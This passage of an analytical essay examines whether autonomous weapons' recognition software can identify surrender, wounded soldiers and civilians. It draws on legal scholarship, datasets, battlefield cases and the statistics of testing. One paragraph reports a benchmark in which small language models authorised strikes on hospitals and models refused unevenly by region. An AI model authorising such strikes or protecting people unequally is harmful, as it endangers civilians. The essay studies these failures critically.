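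Even after ten minutes, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes may be the wrong one. Of the 36 people who moved, six (17%) were incapacitated. If the designers consider attacking an incapacitated person ten times as bad as sparing a lawful target, the system should attack only when the chance of incapacity is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. It would then spare all 100 people. If they gave wrongful attacks a low enough weight, the system could attack the people who moved, so the outcome depends partly on a moral choice that the designers cannot derive from the training data.

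Wood argues that the law takes account of what an attacker can see. Soldiers clearing a trench may hear screams and see that an enemy has lost a limb, whereas a helicopter crew may see only a figure on the ground. Courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so the helicopter crew might lawfully attack someone whom the soldiers would have to spare. Severe wounds alone do not protect a person, because someone who is badly wounded may still be fighting.

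This argument affects whether a strike was lawful, but not whether the person hit was incapacitated. An army could also make its duty easier to meet by choosing a weapon with a poor camera. The ICRC warns that using many weapons that can't recognise surrender or incapacity could amount to fighting on the basis that nobody will survive, which the law forbids. Wood's article also gives a stricter standard, that attackers must either be able to recognise incapacity or attack only when an enemy is clearly not incapacitated. Later, Wood allows that an army might use a very limited weapon in a critical mission despite the risks. The stricter standard would protect all 60 people in the example, but the later one might protect none.

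### Direct participation depends on purpose

The *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* paper sets out the test that the ICRC proposed in 2009. A civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if the act meets all three criteria:

- It is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- It causes that harm directly, in one step or as an integral part of a specific coordinated operation.
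- The person does it to support one side against another.

A camera may record an explosion, but it rarely shows why someone acted or how the act fits into a plan. Under this test, a civilian who keeps watch during an ambush or plants a bomb participates directly, but one who only assembles the bomb's parts does not. Driving a truck full of ammunition counts only if the delivery is an integral part of a specific operation. Two trucks on the same road could therefore have different labels because of orders that neither driver has in writing.

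Even specialists need to be told why people acted. The ICRC (2004) wrote a questionnaire to help experts find out where they agreed about direct participation in hostilities, and told them to assume, unless a question indicated otherwise, that people had acted for reasons related to the conflict. A classifier trained on images doesn't have this information. Intercepted calls or information from local people might supply it, but the system would then be learning from intelligence reports as well as images, and any errors in those reports would become part of its data.

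### Can a dataset cover enough of what people do?

The ICRC argues that a preset target profile cannot account for the "infinite number of constellations of human movement and behaviour" in war. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy to get medical help. From above, that movement could look like an attack.

A machine can learn a category even if its examples vary endlessly. Face detectors, for instance, find people they were not trained on, because new faces resemble old ones in the ways that matter for detection. The danger is that a detector will fail on kinds of cases that differ in those ways and are missing from its training data, as Kramer and colleagues' detectors did on people lying down.

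Individually rare ways of surrendering can together make up a large share of surrenders. Suppose there are 200 unusual ways, each accounting for one surrender in 1,000, or 20% of surrenders in total. A dataset of 500 randomly chosen surrenders has a 61% chance of missing any particular one. On average it would miss about 121 of them, so about 12% of surrenders in actual use would be of a kind absent from the training data. With 5,000 surrenders in the dataset, that share would fall to about 0.1%. More footage can therefore solve this problem in principle, if developers can obtain it and people don't invent new ways of surrendering to drones in the meantime.

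Existing datasets are far smaller and mostly staged. For *Estimation of Human Condition at Disaster Site Using Aerial Drone Images* (2023), researchers made 62 drone videos of simulated disasters. In 45 of them, 20 extras played victims, rescuers and onlookers, dressed to suit their roles. The researchers labelled each person's condition, which is easy when the roles are assigned. But a model could learn to recognise people's costumes instead of their condition. Such a dataset can fully meet the requirement that labellers agree while covering very little of what happens to real casualties.

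The ICRC also points out that a person's status can change within seconds. This is a serious problem for a commander who activates a weapon hours before it strikes, but less so for the classifier, which can keep checking until shortly before impact. The last check must leave enough time to abort, so the system cannot spare a soldier who drops a rifle one second before the explosion.

The right label may also depend on who is attacking. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood imagine a tank brigade meeting an Iraqi platoon in the desert during the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqis have only small arms and no radio, so they cannot harm the tanks or call for help. Umbrello and Wood argue that these soldiers are hors de combat (out of the fight), although they are healthy, armed and not surrendering. If the tanks were escorting foot soldiers,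 the Iraqis could shoot some of those soldiers and would no longer be hors de combat. Footage of the Iraqis alone would look the same in both cases.

Umbrello and Wood accept that others may reasonably disagree about the platoon. Buchan notes that the law does not generally require attackers to offer a chance to surrender first, however outgunned the enemy is. But he accepts that someone can be so completely in an enemy's power that an attack is unlawful even before capture. If Umbrello and Wood are right, developers cannot simply reuse labels made for a tank when training a drone that escorts infantry. They suggest that each autonomous weapon will probably need its own standard. A model could take information about the attacker's own forces as an extra input, which would make the task larger but not impossible.

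### Learning "firing now" instead

Developers could avoid the hardest categories by teaching the system to recognise only people who may be attacked. In conflicts where fighters and civilians look alike, Wood says that attackers often have to treat people as civilians until they commit a hostile act. Hinck and colleagues suggest recognising combatants and excluding everyone else, because they treat anything other than taking an active part in combat as a sign that a person is protected. The strictest version, which Sparrow criticised, has a weapon attack only people who are firing at that moment.

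This category does better on all three conditions. Under both the American and ICRC readings of direct participation, someone shooting at troops is a lawful target. A gunshot produces a flash and a sound that sensors can record. There are also fewer ways to fire a rifle than to be wounded. The greatest advantage for civilians is that the system does nothing when it misses a shooter. The table shows what a perfect detector of gunfire would do in several cases.

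| Person | Result of the rule | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter shooting at troops | Attack | Lawful target |
| Soldier too badly wounded to shoot | Hold fire | Protected |
| Lookout during an ambush | Hold fire | Lawful target |
| Enemy soldier who has paused to reload | Hold fire | Lawful target |
| Medic shooting at looters to defend patients | Attack | Protected |
| Wedding guest firing into the air | Attack | Protected |

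The rule spares lookouts and fighters who have stopped shooting, which leaves the attacker with fewer targets but harms no protected person directly. Wood gives other examples that would be hard to detect, such as calling in mortar fire with a mobile phone or laying a bomb. An army that loses soldiers to such attacks will be tempted to add more behaviours to the list, such as standing near a road with a phone, and each addition would bring back the problem of judging a person's purpose.

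The medic and the wedding guest are more worrying, because the system would attack them even if it detected every shot correctly. If it attacked only people who shot at the attacker's forces, it would spare most wedding guests, but the software would have to estimate where the bullets were going. The system might still attack a medic who was defending patients against soldiers who had attacked them unlawfully.

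The designers must also decide how long "now" lasts. If the label expires half a second after each shot, a fighter who shoots every three seconds has it only a sixth of the time, and it will usually expire before a munition arrives. If it lasts ten seconds, a soldier who fires once, drops the rifle and raises both hands could still have it. A separate surrender classifier could cancel the attack, but then the system would again need to recognise surrender.

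Existing drone datasets give little idea of how accurately a system could recognise shooting in battle. For *Eye in the Sky* (2018), 25 people aged 18 to 25 acted out punching, kicking, stabbing, strangling and shooting in front of a drone flying two to eight metres up. The dataset consists of still images, so a model can learn from it to recognise a shooting posture, but not to tell whether a shot has been fired. Wood describes an imaginary drone that mistakes brooms for rifles, and a model that relies on posture alone might make the same mistake.

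Nearly half of the 10,863 people in the dataset are acting violently, a far higher share than in almost any real crowd. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of shooters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With the dataset's mix of people, about 99% of its alarms would be correct. In a town of 10,000 people where ten are shooting, it would flag nine or ten shooters and about 100 other people, so more than 90% of its alarms would be false. A narrow category such as shooters is therefore safer only if the system almost never applies it to the wrong person.

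### Can a model recognise when it doesn't know?

A system that abstains gives no label when the evidence is too weak. It might attack only if the chance that someone is a lawful target exceeds a very high threshold, hold fire if it recognises a sign of protection, and refer every other case to a human. It would refer all 100 motionless figures in the example, which stops the software from guessing who is wounded but doesn't tell the operator either.

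Abstention works only if the model's confidence falls when evidence is missing, which often does not happen. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* includes 431 answerable questions and 150 that a model should decline to answer. In another test, the researchers replaced the images with ones showing a different treatment. Four models then gave the original answer only 4% to 14% of the time, which suggests that they had been relying on the images. Phi-3.5-Vision still gave it 33% of the time, compared with 67% for the original images and 20% for random guessing, so it was apparently getting some answers from the wording of the questions. Such a model could confidently classify someone as a fighter because of how an operator phrased the question.

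Larger language models may score well on compliance with the law of war and still refuse for the wrong reasons. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0% for compliance, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on limited hardware, scored 31.0%. Small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Refusals also varied by region, and a weapon that refused in this way would protect people according to where they lived. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence was comparable to that in other regions.

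The high score also does not show that the best model could recognise surrender through a camera. In a written scenario, the model can read that a soldier is wounded, but a drone has to work this out from images.

Developers can make abstention more reliable by testing it on cases where the evidence is missing, such as distant bodies whose condition even experts can't determine. They also have to check how often the system abstains. A system that refers 95% of cases to a human may make few mistakes itself, but the operators may have only seconds for each case and start approving strikes without looking closely.

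### What "machines cannot recognise surrender" might mean

Sparrow denies that recognising surrender is impossible for machines in principle, because if humans can do it, a sufficiently sophisticated machine could too. The ICRC comes closer to claiming that it is impossible when it writes that context "can only be reliably assessed by humans". However, its argument mainly concerns weapons that use preset, generalised target profiles, and does not prove that no future machine could interpret context. The ICRC also holds that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful, which is a claim about responsibility and would still apply if a machine made fewer mistakes than a person.

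A weaker claim is that nobody could learn the category from the data a particular weapon's sensors provide. Sparrow's comparison with humans doesn't refute this, since a person watching the same blurred video might do no better. Wood accepts a similar point about fast aircraft, whose pilots have almost no way of telling whether an earlier attack has left soldiers wounded. Limited sensor data is probably the main obstacle to recognising incapacity from a distance. It is also an obstacle to recognising much direct participation, which may depend on a person's plan or motive.

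The most modest claim is that machines have not yet learned to recognise surrender or incapacity. Sparrow expected in 2015 that recognising surrender would remain difficult for perhaps several decades, because computers struggled to recognise objects and because the signals depend on context. Object recognition has improved greatly since then, so the argument now depends more on the second reason. Devitt and colleagues describe recognising protective symbols, basic signs of surrender and potentially people who are out of the fight as problems that range from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". Wood says that machines can already recognise the standard signs.

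The legal scholar Hughes argues that deep learning, the method behind most current image classifiers, cannot understand context and may appear to work as intended when it does not. Hughes therefore opposes using it for target recognition in fully autonomous weapons unless developers can make it explainable and able to understand context. This objection is specific to deep learning, so a different kind of model could in principle avoid it.

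The evidence best supports the claim that a model can learn from examples to recognise clear surrenders, such as a soldier dropping a rifle and raising both hands in plain view, because labellers agree on these cases and a camera can record the signal. Researchers could test whether sensors also record enough to identify incapacity by showing trained soldiers the same footage that the model receives. If the soldiers recognise incapacity much more often than the model does, the footage contains information that the model has not learned to use. If they do no better, the footage may not contain enough information. The researchers would need to know who in the footage had really been incapacitated, so videos of healthy actors would not be enough.

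## What does the record of use in war show?

Few public accounts describe software finding or choosing targets in a real war, and most of them rely on claims by one side. Some concern autonomous weapons, and others concern software that only points things out to people, or machines that people steer. The table shows who decided what in each case, because an error is evidence about machine recognition only if a machine did the recognising.

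| Case | What software decided | What people decided | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut, 2024 | What to strike within an area | The area and the switch to autonomous mode | At least two soldiers dead, one truck hit |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The final target near a petrol station | The station and the type of target | Three civilians dead |
| US Project Maven, from 2017 | Which objects in surveillance images to point out | Whether to attack | Disputed |
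| Surrenders to Ukrainian drones and robots | Nothing about the surrender, as far as is known | Whether the signal meant surrender, and what to do next | Prisoners taken |

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the magazine New Scientist that drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier without a human choosing the targets. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones in a test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and struck. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. In Germany, ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as a manufacturer's claim.

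With the link cut, no operator could watch the strikes. Tom's Hardware reports that people later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Such a flight can show bodies and wreckage, but not what the soldiers were doing just before they died. It also can't give an error rate, because one blast can hit several things and several drones can strike the same one, so the soldiers and truck could have been hit by one drone or by all ten. Nobody has said what happened to any drones that did not hit them.

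Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that the drones could have recognised surrender or wounds. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones as "set to destroy anything in a given area". Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that everything the drones found there would be dead. This was a sales pitch, and the software may have had checks that he did not mention. But if he meant it literally, the drones would have struck even a soldier who had dropped a rifle and raised both hands.

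Choosing the area carefully could have protected civilians if the commanders knew that all of them had left, but it could not have protected wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are usually in the same places as the soldiers an army wants to attack.

The Ukrainian test may not have been the first or last of its kind. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) describes a UN report on Turkish-made drones in Libya that could attack without a data link to an operator. It is unclear from that report whether they killed anyone. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine officially fields no systems that select and attack targets on their own. However, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently, though nobody has reported deaths from it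 there.

### A drone sent to strike fuel tanks

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Operators had directed the drone to that station. Its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, was meant to choose the final target. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

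Both armies had already used image recognition on a large scale, but only to keep a drone on a target that an operator had chosen. According to Meduza, investigators think this drone worked without an operator because it had a camera but no antenna for contact with one, and because none of the roughly six drones in its group transmitted radio signals. They also found small Nvidia computers in the drones. The data were unencrypted, so the investigators could examine the terrain images used for navigation and the code that showed what the software could recognise.

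This evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. Some of it has outside support, because reporters photographed the computers in two wrecked drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But neither of those drones was the one that killed the three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the analysed computers came from drones that had not exploded. Some of what is known about the fatal drone may therefore be inferred from similar ones.

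Accounts of the last seconds also differ. Tu.no reports that the drone crashed into a wall and that its debris killed the three. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that it exploded near sheltering civilians. On the day of the strike, Shpodareva (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, quoted the regional governor as saying that it had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there. Officials had by then counted two dead and nine injured.

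The software had apparently learned to find tanks, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it checked for people at all, or that it misidentified a civilian as a fighter. The deaths are therefore evidence that the weapon failed to take bystanders into account, but they do not show how well its software could tell civilians from soldiers.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by the American research organisation CNA, proposes software that keeps monitoring the area around a target and sends an alert if more people appear. On a drone without a link to an operator, nobody would receive the alert, so the software would have to call off the attack itself. It would also have to do so early, because detecting people beside a wall no longer helps them once the drone is about to hit it.

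Even a perfect approach might have killed people, because exploding propane tanks would have endangered everyone at the station. Humans had chosen a place where civilians stop to refuel, and recognising the tanks more accurately would not have corrected that choice.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a US military programme whose software detects people, vehicles and other objects in images from drones and other sensors. People decide whether to attack what it finds, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Its record can show how recognition software affects human decisions, but not how well a machine would choose targets on its own.

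In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published an investigation with the news site The Intercept. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared US strikes in Somalia before and after the software arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, a date taken from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

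| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

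The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). With numbers this small, chance alone could easily produce that difference.

The totals also depend on which reports Airwars accepts. Airwars' archived tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, includes deaths in declared or likely US actions if US forces confirmed them or Airwars graded the local reporting as at least fair. It counts between 91 and 167 civilian deaths since 2007, whereas US forces had confirmed five. The new investigation's minimum for four of those years is 104, which is more than the tally's minimum for the whole campaign, so the investigation must have used newer data or included cases that the tally left out.

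#### Why the figures do not isolate Maven's effect

Other things changed at about the same time. The War Horse reports that President Trump signed a directive in March 2017 that declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and gave commanders more freedom to strike. The Intercept (2020) reported that the directive removed a rule requiring near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. According to Bot Mutiny, officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

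The number of strikes was already rising before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 14 in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. By Amnesty's counts, which differ from those of Airwars, strikes more than doubled in 2017, when Maven was present for at most the final month.

Maven may still have contributed, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software and compare them with other strikes in the same area under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely releases that information. The investigation therefore supports the conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but it does not show that Maven increased harm.

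It is also unclear how accurate the software was in Somalia. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain under uncertain conditions. Somalia may not have counted as new terrain, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from the country. It is unclear whether "accuracy" refers to missed objects, false detections or both.

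The Intercept's article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir, which supplies the main Maven system, responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but its published reply contains no figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that the US command for Africa said in 2019 that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths since the campaign began, which is still far from Airwars's count.

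#### A correct detection in Syria

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case in which software and people together caused harm. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

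A survivor named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. It did not reveal who was inside, so people had to judge that during a raid, and if Barakat's account is correct, they judged wrongly. A higher detection score would not have prevented that mistake. Better detection can even expose more civilians to such judgements, because it brings more vehicles to an attacker's attention. The outcome also does not show whether the commander trusted the software too much, since people might have attacked the vehicle just as readily if they had spotted it themselves.

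### Soldiers who surrendered to drones and robots

Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to machines since at least 2023, but people were operating them. In late 2022, Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone and follow it to Ukrainian troops. This gave both sides a procedure in advance, so a drone crew did not have to interpret every movement from the picture alone.

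The best-known surrender to a drone depended on more than one gesture. In May 2023, Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut, signalled with his hands to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Ukrainians decided to let him surrender and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. He followed the drone to Ukrainian positions, where soldiers took him prisoner.

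Anitin's gesture was uncertain, but the note let him show that he had understood by following the drone, and the operators could watch whether he did. This check also makes a feigned surrender less useful, since an impostor has to walk into captivity or reveal the trick. A behaviour classifier that labels a two-second clip cannot make this check. A more capable system could in principle drop a note and monitor the response, but nobody has published a test of one that does.

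Soldiers have also surrendered to ground robots. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered after attacks by aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives. As another robot approached, the soldiers displayed a written message that they wanted to surrender, and drones guided them to Ukrainian lines. Someone had to read the message and stop the next attack, because software that recognised only raised hands would have missed it.

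These cases suggest that drone video can contain enough information to recognise some surrenders, at least for a person who can move the camera and communicate. They also show a practical answer to Sparrow's worry about machines that cannot take prisoners, because a drone can lead people to troops who can. Leading them there takes time, battery power and a safe route, all of which were evidently available in both cases. Neither case shows that software could have recognised the surrender without the drone's operators.

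### What nobody has published

No army has published how often its recognition software mistakes protected people for targets in combat. Calculating this rate from a count of the dead would also require knowing how many protected people had been in view.

Sometimes it is unclear whether AI played any part in a strike. In February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reports that a senior technology official at US Central Command said that month that Maven had helped identify the targets. *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), an investigation by The Independent with Airwars, found that the strikes had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI in those strikes. Without a record for each strike, investigators cannot tell whether software pointed out the place where al-Rawi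 died or people chose it without help.

Drones that fly without a link leave even less evidence. Small Wars Journal warns that they may produce no operator logs or video feeds, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can then verify what they detected or targeted. Some evidence did survive in the Zaporizhzhia case, because some of the Russian drones failed to explode and their computers were readable. But investigators cannot rely on finding an unexploded drone with a readable computer, and encryption would make the computer unreadable. Even an intact computer might hold only the map and the code, which show what the drone could recognise but not what its camera recorded before impact. A separate piloted drone could film an autonomous attack from a distance, if the army wanted a record and jamming did not cut the piloted drone's link.

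Surrenders have the opposite problem, because the published videos mostly show successes. An army has good reason to release footage of an enemy soldier reaching safety, which may persuade others to give up, but little reason to release footage of one dying with their hands raised. No public count of the failures exists, so ten videos of successful surrenders could come from 12 attempts or from 1,000. If an unlinked drone kills someone who was trying to surrender, a later flight over the area may reveal only a dead enemy soldier, and the army will probably record a successful strike.

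## How reliable is reliable enough, and could a test show it?

Soldiers sometimes shoot people who are trying to surrender, so a machine that occasionally does the same is not necessarily worse than the soldiers it replaces. Sparrow describes three standards that an autonomous weapon might have to meet to count as reliable. He wrote about surrender, but the standards apply equally well to civilians and the wounded.

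| Standard | What the machine must match | Moral view behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual performance | What soldiers achieve in the field, including careless ones | Consequentialism: the rules exist to reduce harm, so fewer mistakes are an improvement |
| Reasonable effort | What soldiers would achieve if they all made every reasonable effort to check | Duty-based ethics: an army owes people the same care whether it sends a soldier or a machine |
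| Near perfection | Almost no mistakes | A stricter duty-based view: people who surrender have a right to complete protection |

The case for requiring near-perfect reliability depends on the difference between blame and duty. A soldier who checks as carefully as possible and still shoots someone who has surrendered may deserve no blame, because human perception is limited, but the victim still had a right not to be attacked. Sparrow thinks we could demand more of machines, since their perception has no obvious upper limit. He does not choose between the standards, and he accepts that nobody could demonstrate 100% reliability, because a system that has never failed may still fail later.

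A very strict standard can lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 5 of every 100 people who surrender, and a machine would kill 2. If an army waits for a perfect machine, 3 more people in every 100 die than if it had used this one. But this holds only if the machine replaces soldiers one for one. If it is so cheap that the army uses it five times as often, it will encounter 500 surrendering people and kill 10 of them, compared with the 5 soldiers would have killed.

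### How often do people get it wrong?

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that no soldier sees as clearly, reasons as calmly and reads other people's intentions as well as critics of autonomous weapons often assume. In a Human Rights Watch example, a soldier meets a frightened mother whose children are playing with toy guns. A soldier might recognise her fear and spare the children. Heller makes the scene more realistic by supposing that the soldier has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, and that the children are fifteen years old.

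Heller cites several experiments. In a 2002 laboratory study, students and other members of the public briefly saw men holding guns or household objects and had to decide whether to shoot. They wrongly chose to shoot Black men more often than white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well whether the man was Black or white, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody could positively identify as combatants.

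Tiredness also affected soldiers' decisions at a shooting range. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers in a foxhole fired at silhouettes 25 to 100 metres away after spending 49 minutes on either a tiring attention task or a documentary about trains. Heller reports that they fired more mistaken shots after the tiring task. He gives a figure of 33%, but doesn't make clear whether this is the error rate or the increase.

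In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake from August 2009, when he was leading US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan and was 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two fellow Rangers.

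The three reports may have been less independent than they seemed, because people who expect an enemy are more likely to see one. Heller would call this confirmation bias and count it in favour of machines. Ramos instead concludes that a human must still decide, because close combat requires judgement and not just computation, though he thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports. His story supports the claim about software better than the claim about human control, since a human did decide and was wrong. But it does not show that a machine would have done better with the same misleading information.

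Staged tests provide some error rates. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 participants with training ammunition each faced three role players. All 24 shot at the armed attacker. Six shot at the unarmed role player who behaved aggressively, and two at the unarmed one who stayed passive, although both unarmed role players had instructions to obey any command. One participant shot at both, so 7 of the 24 (29%) fired on at least one unarmed person.

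*Heart rate of fire* reports false alarms in about 20% of simulated scenarios, whether or not there was someone participants should have shot. In "fluid" scenarios, where a person's hostility could apparently change, the rate was about 6%. In *A Reasonable Officer*, which tested police, about one in five participants shot a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone at them.

These rates are higher than those on the battlefield, because participants expect a threat and the designers choose scenes that provoke mistakes. Troops who shot a fifth of the unarmed people they met would shoot about 200 of 1,000 unarmed villagers, which does not happen on an ordinary patrol. The rates would help to judge only a machine that took the same test, and none of these studies tested a machine.

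No study here measured what soldiers could achieve with every reasonable effort. Researchers could approximate this by showing rested soldiers the footage the machine receives and giving them time to study it. They could not simply use the results of the best-trained people, because more training can make some errors more likely. In *A Reasonable Officer*, each step up in training brought a 37% increase in the odds of mistakenly shooting a person who held a knife and threatened self-harm.

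### When every drone makes the same mistake

Even an accurately measured human error rate can be a poor standard for judging machines. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each meet one surrendering enemy, and each soldier independently has a 2% chance of wrongly shooting that person. About 20 people would die, and the total would rarely exceed 30.

Suppose 1,000 drones run one model that recognises every surrender except those in which people wave a cloth from a trench. If 2% of the surrenders in a test look like that, the measured error rate is 2%. But if the enemy's commanders have told their troops to surrender that way, the drones could kill everyone who tries to surrender.

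Identical drones that receive the same picture will usually make the same mistake. Soldiers can also share errors, since a whole army can hold the same stereotype or follow a bad order, but they differ in eyesight and experience, and one of them may object. Because the drones are identical, engineers can correct a fault in all of them with one update. They have to find it first, which is difficult when drones without a radio link leave no record of what they saw.

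A drone also has no life to defend, so it can wait until it has a clear view of someone's hands, and the army risks only the drone. The people in the shooting tests had moments to react to what might have been an attack on them. Designers should therefore be able to give a drone a lower error rate than a frightened soldier's.

### Twenty targets among a thousand people

As with the detector of shooters in a town, a low error rate can still lead to many wrongful attacks if most of the people in view are protected. Suppose a weapon searches a village of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are lawful targets. It has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, which would look good in a published test. It selects 19 of the 20 targets, but also about 20 of the other 980 people, so roughly half of the people it attacks are protected.

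In general, if π is the share of people who are lawful targets, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

share of selections that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table shows how much the result depends on π when the weapon stays the same.

| Lawful targets per 1,000 people | Targets selected | Protected people selected | Share of selections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 51% |
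| 200 | 190 | 16 | 8% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |

A buyer therefore cannot tell from the false positive rate alone what share of the weapon's attacks will be wrong. The weapon would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to wrongly select only one person in the village.

It also matters whether the error rate is per person or per pass. If the weapon flies over the village ten times, with an independent 2% chance of wrongly selecting each protected person on each pass, it will select about 180 of them (18%) at least once.

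### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the weapon wrongly attacks a share p of the protected people it meets. The chance that it makes no mistake in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence can rule out every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a mistake, the error rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean trials. If mistakes occur, they need more.

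| Mistakes during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 7,800 |

Published tests are far smaller than this. Clark's field test of military software involved three people. Even if the software had found all three every time, the result would have shown only that it misses fewer than 63% of people like them.

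The trials must also be independent. Ten thousand video frames of 30 actors are closer to 30 trials than to 10,000, because a model that misses someone in one frame tends to miss them in the next. After 30 trials without a miss, the error rate could still be about 10%. And since a model can do well on civilians but badly on people lying down, testers would need about 3,000 trials for each group they want to show is safe. For wounded people, they would mostly have to rely on actors.

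A test this strict will reject many good systems. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. Developers will be tempted to try again. If they run the test ten times on a weapon with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, they have a 40% chance of at least one clean run. A buyer who sees only that run will believe the weapon is safer than it is, so developers need to disclose every test.

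The testers also have to measure recall. A weapon that never attacks anyone would pass all 3,000 trials.

### An enemy who searches for failures

The 3/n rule assumes that the weapon will meet the same mix of cases in use as in the test. An enemy can change that mix. Suppose the software mistakes a certain tool for a rifle, and 1 in 10,000 civilians carries that tool. A test on 3,000 randomly chosen civilians has a 74% chance of including nobody with the tool. If an enemy finds the flaw and gives everyone in a village the tool, the error rate there could rise from 0.01% to nearly 100%.

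In adversarial testing, people play the enemy and search for such flaws. When they find one, they also learn how much effort it takes to exploit. If a small team can make the weapon attack a dummy civilian within a week, an army can probably do so too. But if the team finds nothing, they can't calculate a maximum error rate from that result, because another team may have a better idea. The testers also need to know how the weapon's defences work. Defences against patterned clothing looked strong until researchers designed outfits to defeat those defences.

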